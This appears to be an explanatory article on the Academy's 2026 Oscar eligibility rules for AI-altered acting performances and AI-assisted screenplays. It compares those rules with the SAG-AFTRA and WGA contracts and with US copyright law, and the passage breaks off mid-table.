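# The Academy's 2026 rules on AI-generated actors and screenplays at the Oscars

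## What the Academy announced in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, the film industry membership body that gives out the annual Academy Awards, or Oscars, announced its rules for the 99th awards, which it will present on March 14, 2027. For the first time, the rules set conditions on acting and writing that concern generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from instructions and examples. A role can win an acting award only if a human performed it and consented to the performance. A screenplay can win a writing award only if it is "human-authored". The Academy also reserved the right to ask filmmakers how they used AI. Filmmakers may otherwise still use the technology, and a film with AI-generated material can compete for most of the awards.

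### Who votes and who makes the rules

The Academy has more than 11,000 members, according to the press release that announced the changes, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Most belong to a branch for a single craft, such as acting, writing or casting. The membership grows every year. In June 2026 the Academy invited another 529 people, including the actors Jenna Ortega and Jacob Elordi and the filmmakers Josh and Benny Safdie, according to mxdwn Movies' *The Academy Invites 529 New Oscar Voters* (2026). The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' (2025) rulebook for the 98th awards allows only members with "active" or "life" status to vote.

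Voting has a nominations round and a final round. In most crafts, the branch chooses the nominees, so actors nominate actors and writers nominate screenplays. The wider membership then picks the winner. In a few categories, nominations are open to all voting members. For the international feature award, any voting member who opts in and watches the required films may take part.

Eligibility is a separate matter, which the Academy decides itself. The 98th rulebook allows the Academy to resolve "all questions of eligibility and rules" and to declare any submission ineligible, without appeal. Ineligible performances and scripts do not go to the voters.

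The Academy revises its rules every year. Each branch's executive committee recommends changes, and two other committees do the same for international films and for the scientific and technical awards. The Awards Committee turns these recommendations into rules, and the Board of Governors gives final approval. The next proposals, for the 100th awards, should come from committees whose chairs the Academy appointed in August 2026 (Pond, 2026, *Sean Baker, Rita Wilson, Pam Abdy to Head Motion Picture Academy Committees*).

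The Academy's rulebook has general rules, which apply to every film, and special rules for each award. The paragraph on generative AI is in Rule Two, the general rule on eligibility. In the 98th rulebook, Rule Six covers acting and Rule Twenty-Four covers writing. A condition in the acting rules therefore doesn't apply to other awards, such as cinematography.

### The wording of April 2025

Generative AI entered the rules a year earlier, for the 98th awards. The Academy's Science and Technology Council recommended the two-sentence text, which the Academy published on April 21, 2025 in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). Under these rules, generative AI "and other digital tools" "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". When the Academy and each branch judge an achievement, they are to weigh "the degree to which a human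 was at the heart" of its authorship.

These two sentences are in slight tension. Suppose a production designer used an image generator to develop the look of a set. The opening sentence tells voters to give that fact no weight, but the other tells them to consider how much of the design came from the designer, which may depend on what the image generator contributed. The two are compatible if using a tool doesn't count against the work in itself, but letting the tool make the creative decisions may. The paragraph doesn't say how to measure "degree", however, so each member had to decide where help ended and authorship began.

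The 2025 text was guidance on how to vote and did not make any film, role or script ineligible. The Academy also did not require filmmakers to disclose their use of AI, as the Los Angeles Times journalist Josh Rottenberg noted in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*. Members were therefore expected to weigh human authorship without any assurance that they would learn how a film was made.

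The Academy kept this language for the 99th awards and added new conditions, according to the Associated Press story *Oscars organization expands international film eligibility, addresses AI in new rules*. Both the old paragraph and the new conditions apply to 2026 films.

### The three changes of May 2026

The May 2026 press release lists twelve substantive changes to the awards rules, and three of them concern AI. (The others include permission for an actor to receive two nominations in one category, and a new route into the international feature award through festival prizes.) In the wording of the press release, the three are these:

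- In the acting categories, a role must appear in the film's "legal billing" and must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent".
- In the writing categories, screenplays "must be human-authored to be eligible".
- Under Rule Two, the Academy may request "more information about the nature of the use and human authorship".

The acting condition requires that a role appear in the film's legal billing, meaning the formal credits the film is contractually bound to carry, and that a human demonstrably performed the role with their consent. The word "demonstrably" implies that someone may have to show that a human performed the role, which is stricter than only requiring that a human did so.

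The writing condition is much shorter and seems simpler. The Academy used the verb "codify" to announce it, which suggests that its officers thought human authorship had always been assumed for the writing awards and now wanted to put it in writing. But the press release does not define "human-authored" or specify how much help from software a writer may accept before the term stops applying.

The addition to Rule Two gives the Academy the right to request facts that it needs to apply the other two conditions and that voters need to apply the 2025 paragraph. Unlike those conditions, it disqualifies nothing by itself. It applies to films in every category because it is part of the general eligibility rule. The press release does not specify what would prompt a request or what evidence would satisfy one.

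The main change since 2025 is that the Academy, under the 2026 wording, removes computer-generated performances before the ballot. Under the earlier wording, a member who thought such a performance was the best of the year could vote for it, after considering human authorship as much as they saw fit. Voters now have that discretion only over work that has passed the Academy's test and in categories that have no such test.

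### Why "banned from the Oscars" is wrong

Several outlets described the changes as a ban, including Hypebeast in *AI Actors and Scripts Are Officially Banned From the Oscars* and TheWrap in *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process*. That is a fair enough description of the rules for acting and writing nominations, but when readers shorten it to "AI banned from the Oscars", it wrongly implies that a film must be free of AI to enter.

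The new conditions cover six awards, by TheWrap's count: four for acting and two for writing. The 98th rulebook provided for 24 competitive awards, not counting one for an original musical that the Academy does not give every year, and the Academy announced no new categories in May 2026. Neither condition therefore applies to the other eighteen awards, which include Best Picture, directing, film editing, sound and visual effects.

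Even within the six categories, the rules make only a role or a script ineligible. Binns and Thomas (2026), in a commentary published on May 19, wrote that films featuring AI-generated actors "are now ineligible". That goes further than the announced text, which restricts the roles that can compete for acting awards and does not affect the film's other entries. They correctly add that the rules do not ban AI altogether and that voters must judge whether humans directed the creative work.

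A hypothetical film has a script by two human writers, a cast of ten human actors, and one supporting character who is a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated character presented as an actor and depicting no particular real person. The effects team used generative AI for the backgrounds. The synthetic performer cannot be nominated, but the two writers can, and so can the ten human actors if their roles meet the billing and consent requirements. The film can also compete for Best Picture and visual effects if it meets the ordinary requirements of those awards. The 2025 paragraph still governs those two awards, so a voter may or may not think less of the film because software did so much of the work.

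A film can still be left out of categories that the acting and writing conditions don't cover. In November 2026, the AI-made *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was missing from the list of animated features in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). The film had reportedly been ruled ineligible before then, according to El Khyat's *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (2026).

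### The films to which the rules apply

The rules cover one awards year and apply to feature films that have their qualifying run, a cinema release of at least seven days, between January 1 and December 31, 2026. Entries for the general categories closed on November 12, 2026. For international features, *Rule Sixteen Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award*, from the 99th rules, instead requires a cinema release outside the United States between October 1, 2025 and September 30, 2026. An international film also entered for acting or writing awards must meet the rules for those categories as well.

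The Academy published the conditions four months into the main release period. By then, some 2026 films had already opened, and many more had finished shooting from scripts written years earlier. Their makers had no reason to expect that they might have to show who performed a role or wrote a scene. This is harmless for most productions, because a conventional film leaves plenty of evidence, but it could be awkward for one that used AI heavily and kept poor records.

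Films from 2025 competed at the 98th awards under only the April 2025 guidance. The Academy has not yet announced the rules for films released in 2027, and it could loosen or tighten the conditions. Its press release carries the standard warning that even the rules for the 99th awards are "subject to change".

### The events before the change and the Academy's reasons

AI had been a source of conflict in Hollywood since the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023. The conflict reached the Oscars in the awards season of early 2025, after news that the makers of *The Brutalist* had used an AI tool to enhance Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian accents, according to OPB's *Oscar voters actually need to watch the nominated movies now* (2025). Binns and Thomas also point to the use of AI voice cloning in *Emilia Pérez*. Publicity around Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, and plans for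 a film with an AI-rendered Val Kilmer followed.

Academy president Lynette Howell Taylor explained the new rules to the Associated Press by saying that "humans have to be at the center of the creative process." She expected the Academy's conversations about AI to develop with the technology, but said that human authorship would always stay at the center of its eligibility process. Rottenberg also quotes the Academy on its "commitment to honoring human authorship and artistry."

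The Academy also argued from history, saying in a statement reported in NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) that its standards had always evolved alongside technologies such as sound, color and computer-generated imagery, and that AI was no different. This comparison fits the 2025 paragraph, which treats AI as one more tool, better than it fits the 2026 conditions. Those conditions are based on the idea that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can supply the performance or the script itself.

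None of these statements is about employment. NPR described the changes as "AI protections for actors and writers" and found commenters on social media praising them for protecting creative jobs. Howell Taylor gave a narrower reason, that the awards exist to honor human authorship. A rule can fully serve that purpose by keeping machine-made work off the ballot and still do little for an actor who loses a part to a synthetic performer in a film whose producers never sought an acting nomination.

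The Academy declined to tell the Associated Press whether the performance in the Kilmer film, which its makers had not yet submitted, would be eligible. "We will review that on a case-by-case basis," said chief executive Bill Kramer, who added that the Academy would reassess the subject every year.

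## Which performances can be nominated

To be eligible for an acting award at the 99th awards, a role must be credited in the film's legal billing and demonstrably performed by a human who consented. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences did not define any of these terms in its May announcement.

Someone will have to interpret the new rules, and under the Academy's 98th rulebook, the Actors Branch Executive Committee settles all questions of eligibility for the acting awards. The same rulebook has a clause on dubbed performances, which presumably still applies because the Academy announced no change to it in May 2026. That clause is the best available guide to how the committee might treat a performance that is only partly the actor's own.

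### The role must appear in the legal billing

A performance passes this test if the actor has a contractual credit for the role, which rules out unbilled cameos. The 98th rulebook already excluded uncredited performances.

The announcement doesn't specify whether a line in the closing cast list is enough or the actor needs an individually negotiated credit. It also doesn't specify whose name the credit must carry. A producer could bill a synthetic performer as the lead, so the credit requirement does little by itself to keep AI out of the acting awards. A producer also can't make a performer eligible just by contract, because the 98th rulebook allows the Academy to determine credit itself, whatever the parties have agreed. If a studio credited a star for scenes that a double had acted, the Academy could disagree.

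Billing may matter most for stand-ins who move and speak on set and whose faces are later replaced with someone else's digital likeness. If a stand-in is the only human who performed the role and isn't credited for it, the role has no eligible performer.

A credit doesn't guarantee a place on the list that voters receive. For the 98th awards, that list could include up to ten actors and ten actresses from each film.

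### A human must demonstrably have performed it

An actor who performs on camera, and whose face, body and voice reach the audience more or less as recorded, is clearly eligible for nomination, while a character that software generated from written instructions, with nobody acting it, clearly is not.

The sentence in the announcement doesn't mention AI, so it would presumably also exclude a character that artists animated by hand, without an actor. Animators could argue that they perform too, because the 98th rulebook describes animation as the craft of manipulating images "to produce a performance from inanimate objects". But that argument is weak, because the acting awards are for a performance "by an actor" or "by an actress".

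Eligibility is hard to judge when software has changed an actor's performance. The Academy has set no minimum share of human work. A lenient reading of the rules requires only that a human acted the role, whatever happened to the recording afterwards, while a strict reading requires the performance on screen to be human too. Suppose an actor plays every scene, and the effects team then uses AI to replace the face, change the timing of the expressions and re-create the voice. The role would be eligible on the lenient reading but probably not on the strict one.

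The dubbing clause supports the lenient reading. Under the 98th rulebook, a performance is ineligible if another actor dubbed all of its dialogue. Partial dubbing doesn't affect eligibility, and dubbed singing matters only if the performance consists of nothing else. If the committee treated AI the same way, an actor would lose eligibility only when almost none of their own work remained. The 2025 paragraph would still let voters think less of a heavily altered performance.

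Because of the word "demonstrably", even a real performance could fail if the filmmakers had no evidence of it, such as raw footage.

### The performer must have consented

The rule requires that humans performed the role "with their consent", so the performers themselves must consent. This is a formality for an actor who signs a contract and turns up to work. A film that generated a living star's likeness without permission would not meet this requirement, but it would usually also fail the requirement that a human perform the role, because the star did no acting.

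The consent test matters most when a film uses real acting without the actor's agreement. A studio might build a role from motion-capture data or unused takes it kept from an earlier film. A human performed that material but never agreed to play the new role.

The Academy has not specified whether an actor must consent to the original acting, the making of a digital replica, each later alteration, or use in the particular film. It is also unclear whether an actor can withdraw consent after seeing the finished work.

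The rules also leave a gap where actors consent under pressure. A producer may refuse to hire an actor who declines a digital replica, according to *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin from SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American film and television actors. An actor who agrees in order to get the part has still given contractual consent. The Academy would probably accept that, since any stricter standard would require it to investigate how each actor came to sign.

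### Consent in the union contracts of 2023 and 2026

The union's contracts with the studios contain much fuller consent terms, which the Academy could borrow. AI was a key point of dispute in the 2023 negotiations that led to the actors' strike (Cerrullo, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*). The contract that followed gave actors control over many uses of their digital replicas.

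SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that the producer must give the actor a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" and get a separate signature or initials, so that producers cannot bury the consent among standard terms. The consent covers only identified projects, and an actor cannot sign away all future uses at once. Producers need no separate consent for many routine changes after filming, such as changing pitch or tone or adjusting dialogue. They also need no consent for a replica made without the actor's participation if the US Constitution's First Amendment guarantee of free speech protects the use, as it may in satire or a biographical film.

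SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new contract on June 4, 2026. Only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), and 91.42% of returned ballots were in favor (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, so the 2023 terms will have covered most of the union films that compete at the 99th awards.

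The table compares the AI terms most relevant to acting. It draws on the union's guide to the 2023 contract and on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which describes the deal that members later ratified. Residuals are payments that actors receive when a film is reused, for example on television.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
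|---|---|---|
| Replica built from a film's own footage, without a scan | No explicit mention | Same protections as a replica made from a scan |
| Replica made without the actor's participation, for a film in which the actor did not work | Consent required, with pay open to negotiation | Consent required, with a minimum rate and residuals |
| Digital changes to a performance | No extra consent if they stay within the work as "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | Same, but "scripted" covers only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene |
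| Use of a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent required | Consent required for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Scanning an actor | Notice and consent | The producer must also have a business reason that it could state |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union, then bargaining | Producers also commit not to use one unless it brings "significant additional value" |

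The contract does not define "significant additional value". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds something that neither a human actor nor a digital replica of one could supply. If the union and the producer disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage a human would have earned. The union had been expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", a payment into a fund whenever a production used a synthetic performer, but studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it.

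For that comparison, the 2026 contract allows a digital replica to count as human performance. This makes sense in a labor agreement, because a replica is based on a real actor, whom the producer must ask and pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this is the main difference between replicas and synthetics, and that the two can do nearly the same things. But the Academy is judging acting, and an actor can be paid for a replica without having acted.

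Meeting the union's terms therefore doesn't make a role eligible for an Oscar, and the Academy's consent test can be stricter than the contract. If a biographical film used an actor's replica without permission under the free-speech exception, the producer might comply with the contract, but the role would lack the consent the Academy requires.

### Altered voices in *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez*

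Both films competed at the 97th awards, before the Academy had any rule on generative AI, so they serve only as examples of how the 2026 tests would apply. Both used voice-conversion software from the company Respeecher. Such software learns a target voice from recordings, then converts a line that another person has spoken or sung into that voice, keeping much of the original timing and intonation.

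In *The Brutalist*, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones recorded their Hungarian lines themselves. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, recorded some of the sounds they found difficult, and software blended these into the actors' voices. The director, Brady Corbet, said the software changed only certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue and none of the English. Brody won the Oscar for best actor.

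His role would very likely qualify today. He had the leading credit, he acted the part on camera, and the software corrected his pronunciation in only a small part of the dialogue. He also recorded his voice for this purpose, which is good evidence that he consented. Even a much more extensive correction would not amount to the total replacement that the dubbing clause forbids.

The alteration in *Emilia Pérez* went further. The sound team blended Karla Sofía Gascón's singing with that of Camille, a French singer who co-wrote the songs, so that the character could reach notes outside Gascón's range. But Gascón acted the role and spoke her dialogue, and under the dubbing clause she would have remained eligible even if Camille had sung every song alone. That might not be true for a character who sings throughout the film and never speaks, because the singing might then be the entire performance.

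The dubbing clause applies when "another actor" has replaced the dialogue, so it does not cover a voice clone that reads a whole part from typed text. The committee would have to decide that case under the new performance test. The actor's face and body might be entirely real, but software would have produced every word, so the role should fail by analogy with ordinary dubbing.

### De-aged actors, motion capture and voice roles

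Filmmakers can make an actor look younger in several ways. They can film the actor with extra cameras, build a 3D model of the younger face, and make it follow the actor's expressions. They can also train an AI model on old photographs and footage, then have it repaint the face in each frame to match the actor's performance on set. In both methods, the actor still supplies the movement, the voice and most of the expression.

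An actor who performs a role and is digitally made to look younger should be eligible. Al Pacino and Joe Pesci were both nominated for *The Irishman* (2019), before the rule existed, even though the effects team had made them look decades younger. Eligibility is less clear when a younger double acts the scenes and the star contributes only a face, because the double has performed the role, at least physically, but the star is billed for it. If the star also recorded the dialogue, each of them performed part of the role, and the Academy has not explained how to divide a role between two people.

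Motion capture lets a digital character move and speak as an actor did, even if the character looks nothing like the actor. Cameras or sensors track points on the actor's body, and a small headset-mounted camera often records the face. Software converts the data into the character's motion, which animators then clean up and adapt to the character's proportions.

The performance test does not require a recognizable face, so a billed actor who supplied the body, face and voice of a motion-captured character should qualify. The recordings would help to prove it. The actor's claim also depends on what the animators changed, and is weaker if the captured movements served only as a rough reference for hand-drawn animation. If one person provided the movement and another spoke all the dialogue, the dubbing clause would count against the first person.

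The acting rules for the 98th Academy Awards do not ban voice roles, and an actor who records every line for a film with AI-generated images has plainly performed something. The role is eligible on the lenient reading but may not be on the strict one, because software produced the gestures and facial expressions. The same objection would apply to conventional animation, where animators create most of what the audience sees, so a committee that accepts voice roles in hand-animated films would need a reason to reject this one.

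If the voice is also synthetic, nobody has performed the role. SAG-AFTRA took a similar view in its television animation contract, which recognizes that the term "voice actors" includes only humans, according to the union's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025). The contract's protections also cover replicas that do not sound like the actor's natural voice, which matters because animation actors often invent a voice for each character.

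### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer that the British studio Particle6 introduced in 2025. The studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, is a former actor, and Cerrullo reported that her team went through about 2,000 versions of the character. SAG-AFTRA objected that Norwood "is not an actor", in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune (2026), and complained that the software had been trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment.

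NPR and TheWrap both took the new rule to mean that Norwood cannot win an acting Oscar. They are right that Norwood itself cannot be the nominee, because acting nominations under the 98th rulebook name an individual, and Norwood is not a person who could have performed a role or agreed to do so. The union's complaint about training data is a separate matter. The Academy's rule requires consent from the humans who performed the role, and it would be a stretch to include everyone whose earlier work helped train the software.

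But a human may have acted a role that carries Norwood's name. In a March 2026 music video, van der Velden gave Norwood's on-screen performance and the studio then altered it with AI, according to Creativepool's *Particle6 London*. The studio said that 18 people made the video, and its credits included an actor. If a feature film used the same method, which is close to motion capture, and billed van der Velden for the role, she could argue that she had performed it and was eligible. The committee would need to know how much of her acting remained after the AI changes.

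The definition in the union's 2026 contract could produce a similar result. It says a synthetic is a character that no natural person voices. If van der Velden or another actor spoke the lines, the character would not count as a synthetic, even if the studio still marketed it as an AI actor.

None of this will come before the Academy for the 99th awards, because Norwood's first feature, *Misaligned*, only began development in July 2026 (Considine, 2026, *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*). Norwood is to play an AI being with no experience of life, and Particle6 says that human directors, writers and editors will work on the film. Crabtree-Ireland gave this kind of synthetic character as one example of how producers might justify using a synthetic performer. That argument might help in a union dispute, but it doesn't affect whether a human performed the role.

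### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

Val Kilmer had agreed to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, in a historical film about two archaeologists. He became too ill to film and died in 2025, aged 65. The production company, First Line Films, decided to create the performance with generative AI. ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) quotes the filmmakers as saying that his estate approved the project, was paid and supplied material.

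Sempere (2026), in *As deep as the grave*, put Kilmer's screen time at about an hour of a three-hour film. The filmmakers used photographs and footage from different periods of his life to show the character at several ages, according to The A.V. Club's *An AI-recreated "Val Kilmer" will appear in film*. They also used his voice, which a tracheotomy had damaged. Emanuel Levy's *As Deep as the Grave* quotes the producer, John Voorhees, linking the actor's condition to the character's tuberculosis.

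Kilmer should meet the billing test, since the producers can credit him. The main problem is the performance test. The photographs and recordings are real, but Kilmer made them at other times and for other purposes. He did not choose how Father Fintan would move, pause or react to another actor. If software and the people directing it determined those details, the film uses Kilmer's likeness but he did not perform the role.

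One argument for allowing a nomination is that Kilmer accepted the part, and the director, Coerte Voorhees, said that "this is what Val wanted." Another is that the 2026 union contract treats a replica as human performance for at least one purpose. The Academy could adopt that broader meaning of performance, but it would then have to honor an actor for scenes he never played, which would fit poorly with its stated aim of putting human authorship at the center of eligibility.

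If a stand-in played the scenes and the effects team added Kilmer's face and voice, a human would have performed the role. The stand-in would need the billing and would then face the dubbing problem, since the voice belongs to someone else. Kilmer would still have done no acting in the film.

The family's approval does not make a dead actor's digital replica eligible for nomination. An estate can often license the actor's likeness, and the union contract requires a producer to seek consent from the estate, from whoever else controls the right, or from the union. Consent the actor gave while alive does not automatically end at death. These terms determine whether a producer may use the replica, but the Academy's rule requires the consent of the human who performed. An estate cannot consent on behalf of a performer if there was no performance.

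Actors can win an Oscar after they die, as Heath Ledger did for *The Dark Knight*, but he had agreed to play the part and acted it while he was alive. Even if Kilmer had signed an agreement to the use of a replica, that would have settled only the question of consent. If the Academy decided that a replica counts as a performance, the estate's approval could become decisive, because someone would have to consent in the actor's place.

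The Academy has promised only a case-by-case review, although headlines about a ban on "AI actors" suggest that the Kilmer role is already ineligible. Mouriquand used such a headline in *Oscars* but found the acting rule more ambiguous than the screenplay rule.

The Academy has not had to review the AI Val Kilmer role for the 99th awards. In December 2026 the film was still unreleased, and Coerte Voorhees was cutting it down from a reported four and a half hours, according to The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*. First Line Films expects to release it in 2027, so the role could compete at the 100th awards under that year's rules.

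## Which screenplays can be nominated

A screenplay can compete for a writing award at the 99th Oscars if the film's legal billing contains an explicit screenwriting credit and the screenplay is "human-authored". The credit requirement is older than the AI rules and easy to check. The authorship requirement is harder to apply because the Academy did not define "human-authored".

### The credit and the script

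Under Rule Twenty-Four of the Academy's 98th rulebook, a film needed an explicit screenwriting credit in its legal billing, and credited "production companies or entities of any kind" were not eligible for the writing awards. The May 2026 announcement mentions no change to either requirement. A credit such as "written by ChatGPT" would probably have failed even before the new condition, since a chatbot is unlikely to have a stronger claim than a company.

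The new human-authorship condition matters when the credited writer is a person. If a producer generated a script with AI and took the writing credit, the film's credits would look normal, but the screenplay would not be human-authored.

If writers dispute a credit, the 98th rulebook allows the Academy to declare the work ineligible, or to list the credits as being in controversy and withhold any award until the parties settle. The Academy might have to do either if one credited writer complained that a partner's pages had come from a chatbot.

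Entrants must also submit the final shooting script, a requirement that dates from the 97th awards, according to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 97th Oscars*. The Writers Branch Executive Committee reviews the billing and settles questions of eligibility. The committee can read the finished text in the shooting script but can't learn from it how the writer produced that text.

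The writing condition omits the word "demonstrably", which appears in the acting condition. Binns and Thomas added it when they wrote that scripts must be "demonstrably human-authored", and so did The Next Web. Because the condition itself lacks the word, the committee may be free to assume that the credited writer wrote the script unless it has reason for doubt.

News reports also disagree about how much AI the condition allows. Roya News' *New Changes to Oscar Nomination Rules Amid Artificial Intelligence Debate* took it to mean that humans must have "entirely created" the writing. The Next Web wrote that writers may use AI tools as they use research, outlines or conversations with collaborators, as long as a human authored the work.

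The more lenient reading fits better with the rest of the rules. Under the 2025 paragraph in Rule Two, the Academy is to consider the degree of human authorship, which would serve little purpose in the writing categories if any contribution from AI disqualified a script. But an author is normally the person who supplies the words, so even a lenient committee would have to limit how much of a script AI could write.

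### One script with rising levels of AI use

Suppose Maya Lind has the only writing credit on *Low Water*, an invented drama. Her credit is valid, so her eligibility depends on how she wrote the script.

**Research and spelling.** Maya asks a chatbot how ferry licenses work and lets software correct her spelling. Her screenplay is human-authored on any sensible reading. If "entirely created by humans" excluded it, the phrase would also exclude many scripts typed on an ordinary word processor. The answer could change if she let the software rephrase whole speeches, because it would then be writing some of the dialogue.

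Suppose a screenwriter, Maya, gets stuck halfway through a script and asks a chatbot for ten ideas. She chooses one, in which the older sister has secretly sold the boat, and writes the scenes herself. Her screenplay should still be eligible, since a friend or producer who made the same suggestion would not usually become an author of it. The Academy's wording is less clear if the chatbot supplied a complete outline of forty scenes and Maya wrote only the dialogue. Deciding what happens and in what order is much of the craft of screenwriting, but the announcement does not distinguish the story from the script.

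**A machine draft rewritten by a person.** Maya gives the chatbot a short outline, receives a 110-page draft and spends six months rewriting it. The announcement does not clearly settle whether her screenplay is eligible. If almost none of the draft's lines remain, her case is good, because the screenplay that the Academy receives is in her words. Her work resembles a page-one rewrite, which a contract summary from the Writers Guild of America West defines as replacing "all or substantially all" of an existing screenplay. However, the draft may still have determined the characters and the order of the scenes, which weakens her case. If she changed only the names and a few speeches, she edited a machine's screenplay and should be ineligible.

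Maya writes the script but uses a chatbot's lines for the harbor master, who speaks on 12 of the 110 pages. Her script is ineligible under the strict reading. It is probably eligible under the lenient one, because she created the story, the other characters and the scenes in which those lines appear. The Academy has not specified how much chatbot dialogue is acceptable, or whether the importance of the lines matters. A speech that the ending depends on contributes more to a film than routine announcements about the tides, even if the announcements take up more space.

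If Maya types a paragraph describing the film and submits the screenplay a chatbot produces from it, the screenplay is ineligible on both readings, even if she is credited as the writer. She would have a slightly better argument if she had spent weeks giving the chatbot hundreds of instructions, rejecting scenes and asking for new ones. But a producer who gave a human writer hundreds of notes would not normally count as the screenplay's writer either.

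### The Writers Guild's contract

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, dealt with similar cases before the Academy did. Its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to the guild's *WGA Negotiations* (2023). The law firm McGuireWoods listed three demands they made about AI: that it not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody use the writers' work to train it.

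The resulting contract ran from September 25, 2023 to May 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the full text of Article 72, which contains the contract's AI terms. Because an AI system is not a person, the contract does not count it as a "writer" or its output as "literary material", the contract's term for written work that companies hire writers to create or that they buy from writers.

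Article 72 is mainly meant to stop a studio from generating a script and then paying a human the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must disclose its origin and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay. The AI draft does not count as source material when the Guild determines credit, so the human is the first writer under the contract. If the studio later hires a second person to revise that writer's version, that person may receive only a rewrite fee, because the earlier writer is human.

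If a writer chooses, with the company's consent, to use AI while preparing a script or to include its output, the contract counts the resulting text as literary material and "not material 'produced'" by AI. Identical pages can therefore have a different status depending on whether the studio or the writer used AI to generate them. Article 72 does not limit how much of the text AI can generate.

A writer must get the company's consent before using generative AI, and the company can refuse, for example because the use might weaken its copyright. The company cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script.

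The Guild's next contract took effect on May 2, 2026, the day after the Academy's announcement, and runs until May 1, 2030. According to the Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence*, it keeps all the 2023 protections and also requires companies to notify the Guild when they license scripts, or films made from them, to train a commercial AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. Studios had not wanted to set any such payment in this round of talks, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. These additions cover the use of finished scripts and do not affect who counts as the author.

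No Film School's *The Academy Just Drew a Line in the Sand* described the Academy's condition as directly aligned with the Guild's position that AI cannot author a script. Both hold that a machine cannot be the writer, but when a company consents to a writer using AI, the Guild's contract treats the writer as the source of the text the machine supplied. That protects the writer's pay and credit. An award for writing has a different purpose, and the Academy would have little reason to honor Maya for dialogue she did not write just because a studio had allowed her to use it.

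The Academy could not simply adopt the Guild's terms for every entry, because those terms bind only companies that have signed the Guild's contract, and many films from other countries compete for the writing awards.

### US copyright law

Copyright law covers authorship in more detail. The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, concluded that existing law protects what a human author expresses in a work, even if the work also contains AI-generated material. The report also concluded that the law does not protect AI-generated material without sufficient human control over its expression.

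The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes between AI that assists a writer and AI that replaces one. A writer who uses a chatbot to brainstorm, without copying its answers, keeps full copyright in the resulting text. Someone who revises or arranges AI-generated material can own the copyright in their creative changes or arrangement, but not in the underlying output. The Office decides each case on its facts and, like the Academy, sets no percentage threshold.

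The Copyright Office was firmer about prompts, finding that with the systems then generally available, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control to become the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines how they are expressed. The same prompt can produce quite different results. In the Office's view, repeating or refining a prompt does not make the user the author either, because the user is still choosing among expressions that the system produced.

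The leading court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and listed an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit affirmed in March 2025. The appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because many of its provisions make sense only for people, such as the general rule that measures the length of protection from the author's death. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

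*Thaler* settles little about scripts that combine human and machine writing. Thaler had named the machine as the sole author, so the judges did not have to decide how much human work is enough for copyright. They also declined to consider his argument that making and using the machine made him the author, because he had waived it before the Copyright Office. The decision clearly covers a screenplay with no human author, which the Academy would exclude anyway.

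The copyright test would also be hard to borrow because copyright can protect one part of a script and leave another unprotected. The Copyright Office can register Maya's scenes while excluding the harbor master's lines, but the Academy has to accept or reject the whole screenplay. It would still need to decide how much unprotected material a nominated screenplay may contain.

### Cases on which the standards disagree

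Suppose a studio lets a screenwriter generate a full draft with AI, and she rewrites a quarter of it. Under the Writers Guild's contract, the whole script can count as her literary material, and she can receive the writing credit. Under copyright law, she or the studio would have rights only in her own contribution, including any creative selection or arrangement. The Academy could reasonably find the script ineligible, because AI generated most of the words that reached the screen.

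If Maya secretly asked a chatbot for two lines of dialogue, she would break the Guild's consent requirement, but the effect on copyright would be negligible. It would be strange for the Academy to exclude a 110-page script over two lines, so a breach of the contract is a poor test of whether a screenplay is human-authored.

The table applies the three standards to the versions of *Low Water*. The Guild column assumes that the company consented.

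| Use of AI | Academy's wording | Guild contract | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and spelling | Eligible | Literary material | Protects the script |
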